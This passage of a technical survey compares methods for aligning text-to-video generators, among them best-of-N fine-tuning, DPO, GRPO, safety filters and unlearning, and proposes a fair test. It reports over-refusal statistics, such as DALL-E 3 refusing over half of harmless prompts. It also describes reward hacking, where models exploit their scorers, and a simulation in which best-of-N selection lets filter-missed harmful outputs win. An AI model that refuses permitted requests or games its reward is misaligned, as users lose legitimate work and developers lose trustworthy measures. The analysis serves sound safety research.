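A fixed threshold can also discard too much. *Safety Game* (2025) compared two ways of using the same safety scores to choose language-model responses to 440 prompts. Applying the best threshold gave a safe response for 338 prompts, while limiting the total risk of a mixture of responses gave one for 419. The difference came from borderline responses that people considered safe but the threshold rejected.

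Other work on language models addresses the opposite error, where unsafe responses pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost score and requires the total to stay below the limit. For pairwise training, *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which swaps the two responses in a pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. A safe response is then always preferred to an unsafe one, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight.

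### A filter is less reliable when N is large

A safety filter misses some harmful videos, and ranking by helpfulness can then select them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with three types of candidate: safe ones, unsafe ones that the filter wrongly accepts, and unsafe ones that it correctly rejects. The wrongly accepted candidates are rare, but the reward model sometimes overrates them by a large amount. As N increased from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected candidates that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%.

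The simulation used extreme values of N, and the effect disappeared when the missed candidates had no reward advantage. Harmful videos may well have one, because they often follow a harmful prompt most closely, and helpfulness judgments depend mostly on instruction following.

Suppose that 50% of the candidates for a harmful prompt are safe, 45% are harmful and rejected, and 5% are harmful but accepted. If the accepted harmful videos always rank highest for helpfulness, they win as follows:

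| N | Harmful winners among prompts with an accepted candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 56% |

A large N is therefore risky for harmful prompts even with a filter. One safeguard is to use a small N for these prompts and a larger one for neutral prompts. Another is to pick at random among the accepted candidates, which keeps the share at 9% for any N but gives up the gain in helpfulness.

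### There is no standard way for a video model to refuse

Dai and colleagues point out that a video model, unlike a language model, cannot decline a request and explain why, which makes the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness stronger than it is for text.

Best-of-N selection can't solve this by itself, because it only amplifies what the base model already produces, and a text-to-video model almost never produces a refusal. The developer would have to add refusals by hand, for example by pairing every harmful training prompt with the same short clip of a message declining the request.

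SafeSora did not test such a clip. A single repeated video should be easy for a generator to learn, and users would understand it. But the generator might also show it for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or mix it with the requested scene in unclear cases. The scorers could also misjudge it, because SafeSora's preference models fill missing frames with black ones and so would treat a plain black clip like a missing video.

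Unnecessary refusals can be common in image generators. In *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of refusals, the web version of DALL-E 3 responded safely to 82.5% of harmful prompts but refused 51.7% of harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost no prompts in either group.

A test of refusals therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts, and should count refusals separately from harmful videos. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, measures how often a system fails to refuse a harmful request and how often it produces harmful content. A single safety score would hide cases where a model responds to a violent prompt with a video of an empty street, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful video.

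### Training towards a safe alternative

A generator can change only the harmful part of a scene instead of refusing the prompt. *FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk et al., 2026) trains HunyuanVideo to do this with pairs of prompts, one harmful and one safe. A frozen copy of the model processes both prompts. The trained copy receives the harmful prompt and learns to match the frozen copy's internal response to the safe one, but only in the part of the frame that contains the harmful element. A second loss keeps the rest of the scene unchanged.

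On prompts from SafeSora and another benchmark, T2VSafetyBench, the average share of unsafe videos across five categories fell from 59.06% to 12.58%. The share fell to 4% for terrorism but was still 28.89% for racism, perhaps because racism often depends on the meaning of a whole scene rather than on one object.

Rudnik and colleagues also compared several methods for removing nudity. The scene similarity in the table measures how closely a video resembles the original model's video for the same prompt, and the VBench total covers ordinary prompts:

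| Method | Unsafe videos | Scene similarity | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HunyuanVideo | 53.14% | | 81.05 |
| Negative prompt | 55.79% | 0.59 | 82.22 |
| SAFREE | 26.11% | 0.50 | 74.21 |
| T2VUnlearning | 22.98% | 0.39 | 79.42 |
| ESD | 1.76% | 0.20 | 73.02 |
| FOMO | 19.54% | 0.65 | 80.04 |

ESD, which fine-tunes the model away from an unwanted concept, removed almost all nudity but made the model respond worse to ordinary prompts. FOMO preserved much more of the model's ability but left about one video in five unsafe. Neither is clearly better, because the acceptable balance between safety and ability depends on who uses the generator.

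FOMO resembles SafeSora's pairing of original prompts with videos from softened ones. The main difference is that in FOMO the developer specifies the safe alternative, while SafeSora relied on a refiner that may not have softened the prompt. FOMO's results suggest that the pairing can work if the replacement is reliably safe, but someone has to define a replacement for every type of harm.

*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) presents a related method that also needs very few examples. It uses five pairs of safe and unsafe examples to calculate a change to the model's weights, without fine-tuning. The paper reports up to 72% fewer unsafe videos. The method suppresses unwanted content but does not produce a refusal message, despite its name.

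Kundu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and instead find a direction in the network's internal activations that separates safe from unsafe videos, which they add during the first half of denoising. Across nine models, the average share of safe videos on SafeSora prompts rose from 51% to 74%. Visual quality fell, as judged by a reward model that preferred the altered videos in only 38.9% of comparisons (50% would mean no change). A developer could use this method to produce safe candidates for best-of-N fine-tuning, then check whether the fine-tuned model stays safe without it.

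### Handling harmful requests before generation

The refiner can also deal with harmful prompts by removing harmful elements from the text before the prompt reaches the video model. In *VPO*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a refiner based on Llama 3 8B to do this. They first fine-tuned it on rewrites that GPT-4o had checked for harmful content and missing details. They then applied DPO using GPT-4o's corrections to flawed prompts and a preference model's scores for videos generated from the refined prompts. Only prompts that passed the text check were included in the video comparison.

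In one of their experiments, human raters judged videos from a refiner trained with video scores alone to be less safe than those from the refiner before DPO. With text feedback added, they judged the videos safer than those from before DPO. SafeSora's refiner also learned from scores for finished videos, so a direct check of the wording might have helped, although SafeSora's score did include harmlessness.

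The effect on the prompts was small. Of the rewrites of 500 test requests for one generator, four were unsafe before DPO (0.8%), ten after DPO with video scores alone (2.0%) and three after DPO with both kinds of feedback (0.6%). The safety ratings covered only 200 requests. VPO's refiner refused none of the 500 requests, whereas GPT-4o refused 2.6% when it rewrote the prompts. A user who makes a harmful request therefore gets a safe video on a related subject and may not know that the system changed the request.

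A filter can block the request instead. In a test on Wan2.1-1.3B, Kundu and colleagues found that a prompt filter raised the share of safe results from 52% to 67%, while their own method raised it to 72%. When harmful prompts were disguised, the filter raised the safe share from 42% to 61%, a larger gain than on ordinary prompts, and their method raised it to 79%. These figures do not support their claim that the filter's safety rate collapses when attackers disguise harmful prompts.

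A filter or refiner suits a hosted service, where the developer controls every request and can correct mistakes without retraining the generator. It offers little protection for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the generator can run it without the filter. The generator itself then has to be safe, and the developer should test it on the original harmful prompts with the refiner switched off.

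## How it compares with other alignment methods, and how to test it fairly

Three studies of text-to-video models compare training on good videos alone with DPO, which also learns from bad ones. All three report results for "SFT", but the label means something different in each study. Liu and colleagues train on the best of four videos from the model itself, which is best-of-N fine-tuning. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* uses the preferred video from each pair, with videos made by other generators. *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own videos without any selection. In that study, the closest match to best-of-N fine-tuning is RWR with accept-or-reject feedback. If accepted videos have a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0, RWR trains only on the accepted videos.

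DPO performed best in all three studies, but sometimes by a tiny margin, and the methods differed in more than their use of rejected videos.

### The best of four against DPO

Liu and colleagues trained for 3,000 updates with eight examples each, or 2.4 passes over their 10,000 winners. DPO ran with the same settings but also received the worst video from each group of four. These are the VBench scores, with PickScore as a separate preference model:

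| Generator | Training | Total | Quality | Semantic | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | None | 80.44 | 82.20 | 73.42 | 20.65 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Best of four | 78.78 | 79.90 | 74.32 | 20.35 |
| VideoCrafter2 | DPO | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 | 20.65 |
| CogVideo | None | 79.30 | 82.35 | 67.10 | 19.81 |
| CogVideo | Best of four | 79.64 | 82.74 | 67.23 | 19.79 |
| CogVideo | DPO | 79.80 | 83.00 | 66.99 | 19.79 |

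Best-of-N fine-tuning was worse than no training on VideoCrafter2 but helped slightly on CogVideo, where DPO beat it by only 0.16 points. The CogVideo figures don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that DPO has a clear advantage on both generators.

Training VideoCrafter2 on the winners lowered its quality score by 2.3 points and raised its semantic score. This is strange because the score that picked the winners gives visual quality and motion together 24 times the weight of text alignment, so the winners should have had above-average quality. The result suggests that the damage came from the training and not from the selection. Liu and colleagues used DPO's learning rate and number of updates for the baseline and do not report tuning them separately. The two losses produce gradients of different sizes, so a learning rate that suits one can be too high for the other.

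Liu and colleagues also gave DPO an advantage unrelated to the rejected videos by giving extra weight to pairs with unusual scores. Without that weighting, DPO scored 80.89, which cuts its lead over the baseline from 3.15 points to 2.11. Even the 80.89 is uncertain, because it matches the doubtful result for N = 2 to two decimal places.

The benchmark was not independent of the ranking score either, because Liu and colleagues built that score from the same kinds of scorers that VBench uses. They report no human ratings. On PickScore, which they did not use in the selection, VideoCrafter2 scored the same with DPO as without it.

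The total also doesn't show that VideoCrafter2's videos moved less after DPO. Their dynamic degree fell from 42.50 to 32.64 and their motion smoothness from 97.73 to 92.18, while their score for showing the right scene rose from 55.29 to 71.07.

### Preferred videos from other generators

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* fine-tuned an internal flow model with 1 billion parameters. VideoReward, the paper's preference model, relabelled the training pairs. Every method then trained LoRA matrices for one epoch at the same learning rate. Finally, VideoReward compared each fine-tuned model's videos with the base model's, using identical seeds. In the last three columns, 50% means no change:

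| Training | VBench total | Wins on visual quality | Wins on motion | Wins on text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.19 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Preferred videos only | 82.31 | 61.27% | 76.13% | 46.35% |
| RWR | 82.27 | 59.05% | 69.70% | 48.35% |
| DPO | 83.41 | 90.95% | 81.01% | 68.26% |

The win rates come from VideoGen-Eval, a set of prompts for recent generators. Training only on preferred videos clearly improved motion, but the generated videos followed their prompts slightly less well. DPO improved all three dimensions.

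The one exception was on a harder set of prompts, where the model trained on preferred videos won 76.06% of its motion comparisons with the base model and DPO won 71.43%. These percentages are consistent with a set of about 71 prompts, so the difference is only about four videos.

Part of the weakness in text alignment came from averaging the three scores to choose the preferred videos. When they were chosen by text alignment alone, training on them won 53.81% of the text comparisons on VideoGen-Eval instead of 46.35%. DPO still did better, with 65.49%.

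VideoReward both supplied the labels and scored the results. This was deliberate, with VideoReward standing in for true human preferences. The experiment therefore measures how well each method raises a given score, not which videos people prefer. The only human comparison was between the DPO model and the base model.

The videos came from other generators, which also makes this a poor test of best-of-N fine-tuning. A model trained on the preferred clips learns those generators' style and typical faults along with the qualities that made the clips preferred. DPO largely avoids this because traits shared by preferred and rejected clips mostly cancel out. Best-of-N fine-tuning avoids it too, because the model trains on its own clips, so DPO's advantage over best-of-N may be smaller than the table suggests.

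### Separating selection from training

Furuta and colleagues provide the most useful evidence, because they trained one model without selection and had people rate the results. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter generator on short clips of objects in motion. For each of 120 prompts, such as one about taking a bottle from a shelf, the generator made 128 videos, or 15,360 in total. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected each video for coherence, physical accuracy and whether the action was completed. After fine-tuning, Gemini and human raters applied the same yes-or-no test to videos for the training prompts and for 40 new ones:

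| Training | Gemini, training prompts | Gemini, new prompts | People, training prompts | People, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.02% | 51.56% | 19.79% | 18.13% |
| All own videos ("SFT") | 55.94% | 47.50% | 23.65% | 13.44% |
| RWR with Gemini's feedback | 58.23% | 50.94% | 33.65% | 23.44% |
| DPO with Gemini's feedback | 56.56% | 55.00% | 36.04% | 28.13% |

By Gemini's ratings, training on accepted videos helped only with prompts used in training, which Furuta and colleagues call overfitting. But with eight videos per prompt, the new prompts supplied only 320 ratings, so the decline from 51.56% to 50.94% is a difference of two videos. Human raters accepted more videos after training, with 58 of 320 accepted before fine-tuning, 75 after RWR and 90 after DPO.

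In human ratings on new prompts, training on all of the model's own videos lowered acceptance by 4.7 points. Training on only the accepted videos gave acceptance 10.0 points higher than training on all of them, and DPO added another 4.7 points. If the 320 ratings were independent, the effect of selection would be far larger than chance variation, but DPO's additional gain would not be. Videos for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger than it would be for independent ratings.

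DPO's advantage looks more convincing across different scorers. Furuta and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and a measure of movement instead of Gemini's feedback. People accepted 22.50% to 25.00% of the DPO models' videos for new prompts, always more than the 18.13% for the untrained model. The acceptance rate for RWR ranged from 10.00% to 21.56% and was higher than the untrained model's only with HPSv2. Continuous scores often vary little between videos, so RWR may have given almost every video the same weight, which would be close to training without selection.

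All of these percentages are somewhat optimistic because the researchers generated 32 videos per prompt, averaged the top eight, and reported the best results among the last five saved versions of each model. They saw no improvement from fine-tuning existing open generators, which they attribute to those models' limited ability to show objects interacting. Gemini accepted no more than 12.5% of the videos from any of the three open models they tested.

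### What a rejected video can add

Furuta and colleagues suggest that training without rejected videos generalises poorly because nothing directly lowers the probability of bad samples. They present this as a guess. The DPO loss shows how it could work. Let $E_w$ and $E_l$ be the trained model's denoising errors on the winning and losing videos, and let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be how far those errors exceed the frozen reference model's errors. Then

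$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to a given difference in error. The gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\right)\big(\nabla E_w-\nabla E_l\big)$$

Best-of-N fine-tuning uses only $\nabla E_w$, whereas DPO also subtracts the gradient for the losing video. If both kite videos have a bent horizon but only the loser has a melted arm, much of the horizon's gradient cancels, while the arm's remains. Two seeds rarely produce the same background, so in practice this cancellation happens over many pairs. The factor $\sigma$ also shrinks as the model learns to favor the winner over the loser, which weakens further updates from that pair.

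A test by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that the choice of loser matters. Pairing the best video with the worst gave a VBench total of 81.93, while pairing it with each lower-scoring video gave 80.80. The winner was the same in both cases, but the second approach also produced more pairs for each prompt, so the losers were not the only difference.

The frozen reference model is a bigger complication. DPO compares every error with the reference model's error, which discourages needless changes, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. Training a model on winners with a penalty for moving away from the base model would separate the effect of the reference model from that of the losing examples, but none of the three studies reports doing this. Zheng and colleagues report that training on positive images alone collapsed, which also suggests that negative examples are useful, although their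 setup was quite different.

Rejected videos probably help, but nobody has measured by how much. The published gaps between DPO and SFT also depend on the reference model, how each method was tuned and sometimes extra weighting.

### How DPO fails

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can fall while the model gets worse at both videos. If $\beta$ is 500 and the model's error rises by 0.001 on the winner and 0.005 on the loser, the loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.31. This may help explain why long training with DPO badly damaged video quality in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* even as the targeted scores improved.

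The same paper shows how a small change to the loss can cause reward hacking. Deriving DPO for flow models gives a $\beta$ that shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises, as $\beta(1-t)^2$. That version won 88.44% of comparisons with the base model on visual quality and 91.23% on motion, but only 28.14% on text alignment. Its VBench total fell to 80.90, below the 82.31 for training on preferred videos alone. Using a constant $\beta$ fixed the problem.

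DPO with a poor ranking can do worse than best-of-N fine-tuning with a better one. When Liu and colleagues ranked videos by subject consistency alone, DPO lowered VideoCrafter2's total score from 80.44 to 77.05, and even its subject consistency score fell from 96.85 to 94.25. Furuta and colleagues found that as DPO training with HPSv2 went on, the HPSv2 score rose but Gemini accepted fewer videos.

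DPO can also gain less than RWR from repeated rounds. With Gemini's feedback, the share of videos that Gemini accepted across all prompts rose from 52.66% to 56.41% after one round of RWR and to 58.83% after a second. DPO reached 56.17% and then 56.25%. Furuta and colleagues suspect that both videos in a pair become about equally good after the first round, which makes the labels unreliable. They recommend DPO for a fixed dataset, and RWR when the developer can run several rounds or cares mainly about a known set of prompts.

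### GRPO uses the whole group

GRPO assigns every candidate a positive or negative weight, called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of candidate $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward of all the candidates for the prompt, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. For the four kite videos, the weights are:

| Video | Score | Best-of-N | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
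| No child | 0.42 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Releases the kite | 0.71 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Melted arm | 0.18 | 0 | −1.48 |
| Never lets go | 0.66 | 0 | 0.79 |

GRPO learns most from the melted arm, which best-of-N fine-tuning discards. It also rewards the near miss almost as much as the winner.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, applied this to HunyuanVideo, a large open generator, using 64 H800 graphics cards. All candidates for a prompt started from the same noise and varied through randomness added during denoising. Using different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. Best-of-N fine-tuning, by contrast, usually gets its variety from different starting noise, by changing the seed for each candidate.

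VideoReward's visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report these as gains of 56% and 181%, but the percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. VideoReward also supplied the training reward, so the human test is better evidence: raters preferred the new model's videos in a test with 200 prompts. Xue and colleagues left text alignment out of the reward because its score was unstable, so the gains do not show that the model follows prompts better.

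The paper's main comparison of methods used still images. GRPO raised Stable Diffusion's HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, reward gradients raised it to 0.357, and an online version of DPO raised it only to 0.241. The comparison did not include training on winners alone.

Xue and colleagues also combined GRPO with best-of-N selection on Stable Diffusion. They generated 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt, then trained on the eight best and the eight worst. With larger pools, the reward rose in fewer updates. Under the normal model, the best eight average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 16 and about 2.2 in a pool of 256. But the larger pool needs 16 times as many images for the same number of training examples, so they left the method as an option. It is also unclear from this result whether the best or the worst images sped up training.

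GRPO can also exploit a scorer. On FLUX, another image generator, training with HPSv2.1 as the only reward raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. When Xue and colleagues added a CLIP reward, the GenEval score rose to 0.687.

### A closely matched comparison outside video

In October 2026, Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning under more careful controls, using the language model and counting problems described earlier. On the easy and mixed problem sets, each method had the same 100 problems, the same checker and 19,200 generated answers. To avoid a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling on each problem set and only one for GRPO.

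| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Those solved in some attempts but not all | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The figures are accuracy on new problems, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%. GRPO's advantage came mainly from hard problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0%, the rejection-sampling models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%.

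Part of the difference came from the age of the data. GRPO generated new answers after each of its 300 updates, while rejection sampling used answers from the original model. When Chaudhry ran rejection sampling in three rounds, accuracy on the last set of problems rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its much more frequent updates, or both.

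Like best-of-N fine-tuning, GRPO made the model more reliable mostly by making its existing good outputs more frequent. It did not clearly increase the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98.0% of a sample of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

Video scorers make many more mistakes than a program that checks a numerical answer, and best-of-N avoids rejection sampling's imbalance towards easy problems. The study is therefore more useful for designing a comparison than for predicting results in video.

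### Using bad samples without GRPO's machinery

DiffusionNFT, the method from Zheng and colleagues, uses both good and bad images with a loss much closer to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}=r\,\lVert u^{+}-u\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert u^{-}-u\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the true velocity for a generated image and $r$ is its reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If $d$ is the new model's prediction minus the old model's, then $u^{+}$ is the old prediction plus $\beta d$ and $u^{-}$ is the old prediction minus $\beta d$. Fitting $u^{-}$ to bad images therefore moves the new model away from them. Like best-of-N fine-tuning, the method needs only finished images and their scores, and it works with any solver.

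In tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than FlowGRPO. It reached a GenEval score of 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while FlowGRPO reached 0.95 in more than 5,000. These gains were on the score used for training. A separate run that combined five rewards also improved results on three scorers not used in training. ImageReward, for example, rose from 0.85 for the original model with guidance to 1.49 for the fine-tuned model without guidance.

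Zheng and colleagues tested only images. RVM, the velocity-matching method from the section on costs, takes a similar approach for video. A developer who already has a working best-of-N pipeline may find these methods easier to add than GRPO, because they can reuse the solver and most of the training code.

### Reward gradients

A reward gradient shows how to change a video's pixels to raise its score, so it contains far more information than a ranking, but it also gives the generator a direct way to exploit the scorer. *Diffusion-DRF* tries to make this harder by asking a frozen vision-language model many specific questions. For each prompt, a language model lists the objects, actions and relations that should appear and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Other questions cover physical plausibility and visual quality, with a real video of the same scene for comparison. The gradient comes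 from the probability of the desired answers and their written explanations.

The training set had 5,077 captioned videos and 24,252 questions. Wan2.1-1.3B's score on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark with a different scale from VBench, rose by 2.39 points to 55.38. The next-best method in the test, which used VideoReward, scored 1.83 points lower. This method takes much more memory than training on best-of-N winners because the gradient has to pass through the vision-language model, the video decoder and the last few denoising steps.

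Liu and colleagues also tested VADER, an earlier method that uses reward gradients, on VideoCrafter2. VADER's VBench total was 80.59, slightly above the base model's 80.44 and well above the 78.78 for best-of-four fine-tuning. But they evaluated published weights, which VADER's developers had trained on different data and with a different reward, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same information.

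### A fair test

A fair test needs more than a base model and two fine-tuned ones. The following comparison separates the effects of training, selection and rejected videos:

| Model | How to produce it | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A. Base | Generate one video per prompt | The starting point |
| B. Random selection | Fine-tune on one random candidate per prompt | B − A: training on the model's own videos |
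| C. Best-of-N fine-tuning | Fine-tune on the highest-scoring candidate | C − B: selection |
| D. Winners with a restraint | As C, with a penalty for moving away from the base model | D − C: staying close to the base model |
| E. DPO | Train on the best and worst candidates | E − D: mainly the rejected videos |
| F. Best-of-N sampling | Generate N videos with the base model and keep the best | F − A: selection without training |

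**Candidates and prompts.** Models B to E should all use the same saved candidates and scores. The developer also needs one set of prompts for choosing settings and another for the final test, and neither set should appear in training, because gains on training prompts can fail to carry over to new ones. After fine-tuning, people accepted more of the videos from Furuta and colleagues' unselected model for training prompts but fewer for new prompts.

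**Compute.** Generating candidates usually takes most of the compute, so the number of generated videos is the most important quantity to match. With 40,000 videos, best-of-N can use four candidates for each of 10,000 prompts, and GRPO can use 5,000 groups of eight. GRPO can't reuse best-of-N's candidates because it generates new videos as it trains. A fair comparison should therefore also include a version of best-of-N that splits the same number of videos across several rounds.

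Training compute also differs. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, one DPO update on a pair takes about 2.7 times as much as one ordinary update on the winning video, because DPO processes two videos and also runs the reference model on both. A fair test should allow best-of-N fine-tuning enough extra updates to match DPO's compute but not require them, since more training can also damage the model.

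Each method needs the same number of tuning runs. Three learning rates and three training lengths give nine combinations, which is what Chaudhry used for each set of problems. The comparison is unfair if the baseline just reuses DPO's settings. The guidance scale also needs tuning for each model, because fine-tuning can change the best value.

Best-of-N sampling serves as an upper reference for fine-tuning because it shows how much the scorer can improve quality by selecting among the base model's videos. If A, F and C are the independent quality scores for the base model, best-of-N sampling and the fine-tuned model, then (C − A) / (F − A) is the share of that gain that fine-tuning retained. For example, if the base model scores 50, best-of-four sampling 60 and the fine-tuned model 54, fine-tuning has retained 40% of the gain. A fine-tuned model can exceed this reference through repeated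 rounds or learning across prompts. If F is no better than A, the problem is the scorer or the candidates, and changing the training method won't fix it.

The scorer that picked the winners will overrate both C and F, so a second preference model trained on different data gives a better estimate. VBench counts as independent only if neither its metrics nor closely related ones were used to pick the winners.

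**Human ratings.** Raters should see two videos for the same prompt in random order, without knowing which model made them, and be able to declare a tie. Comparing C directly with E is most useful, because win rates against the base model don't show which of two improved models people prefer. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 800. Each comparison should use a different prompt, since repeated comparisons on one prompt add less information.

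A fair test should report dynamic degree and motion smoothness alongside the overall score. Raters should judge motion separately from appearance by comparing it with what the prompt describes.

Every fine-tuned model should be trained at least three times with different random seeds. The runs can share their candidates, which keeps the extra compute manageable. Before training, the developer should write down which comparison matters most and how large a difference will count. Chaudhry required a difference of more than twice the standard deviation between runs, and an effect in the same direction on a second test set. By that standard, the single-run lead of 0.16 VBench points in Liu and colleagues' CogVideo test would not count as evidence for either method.
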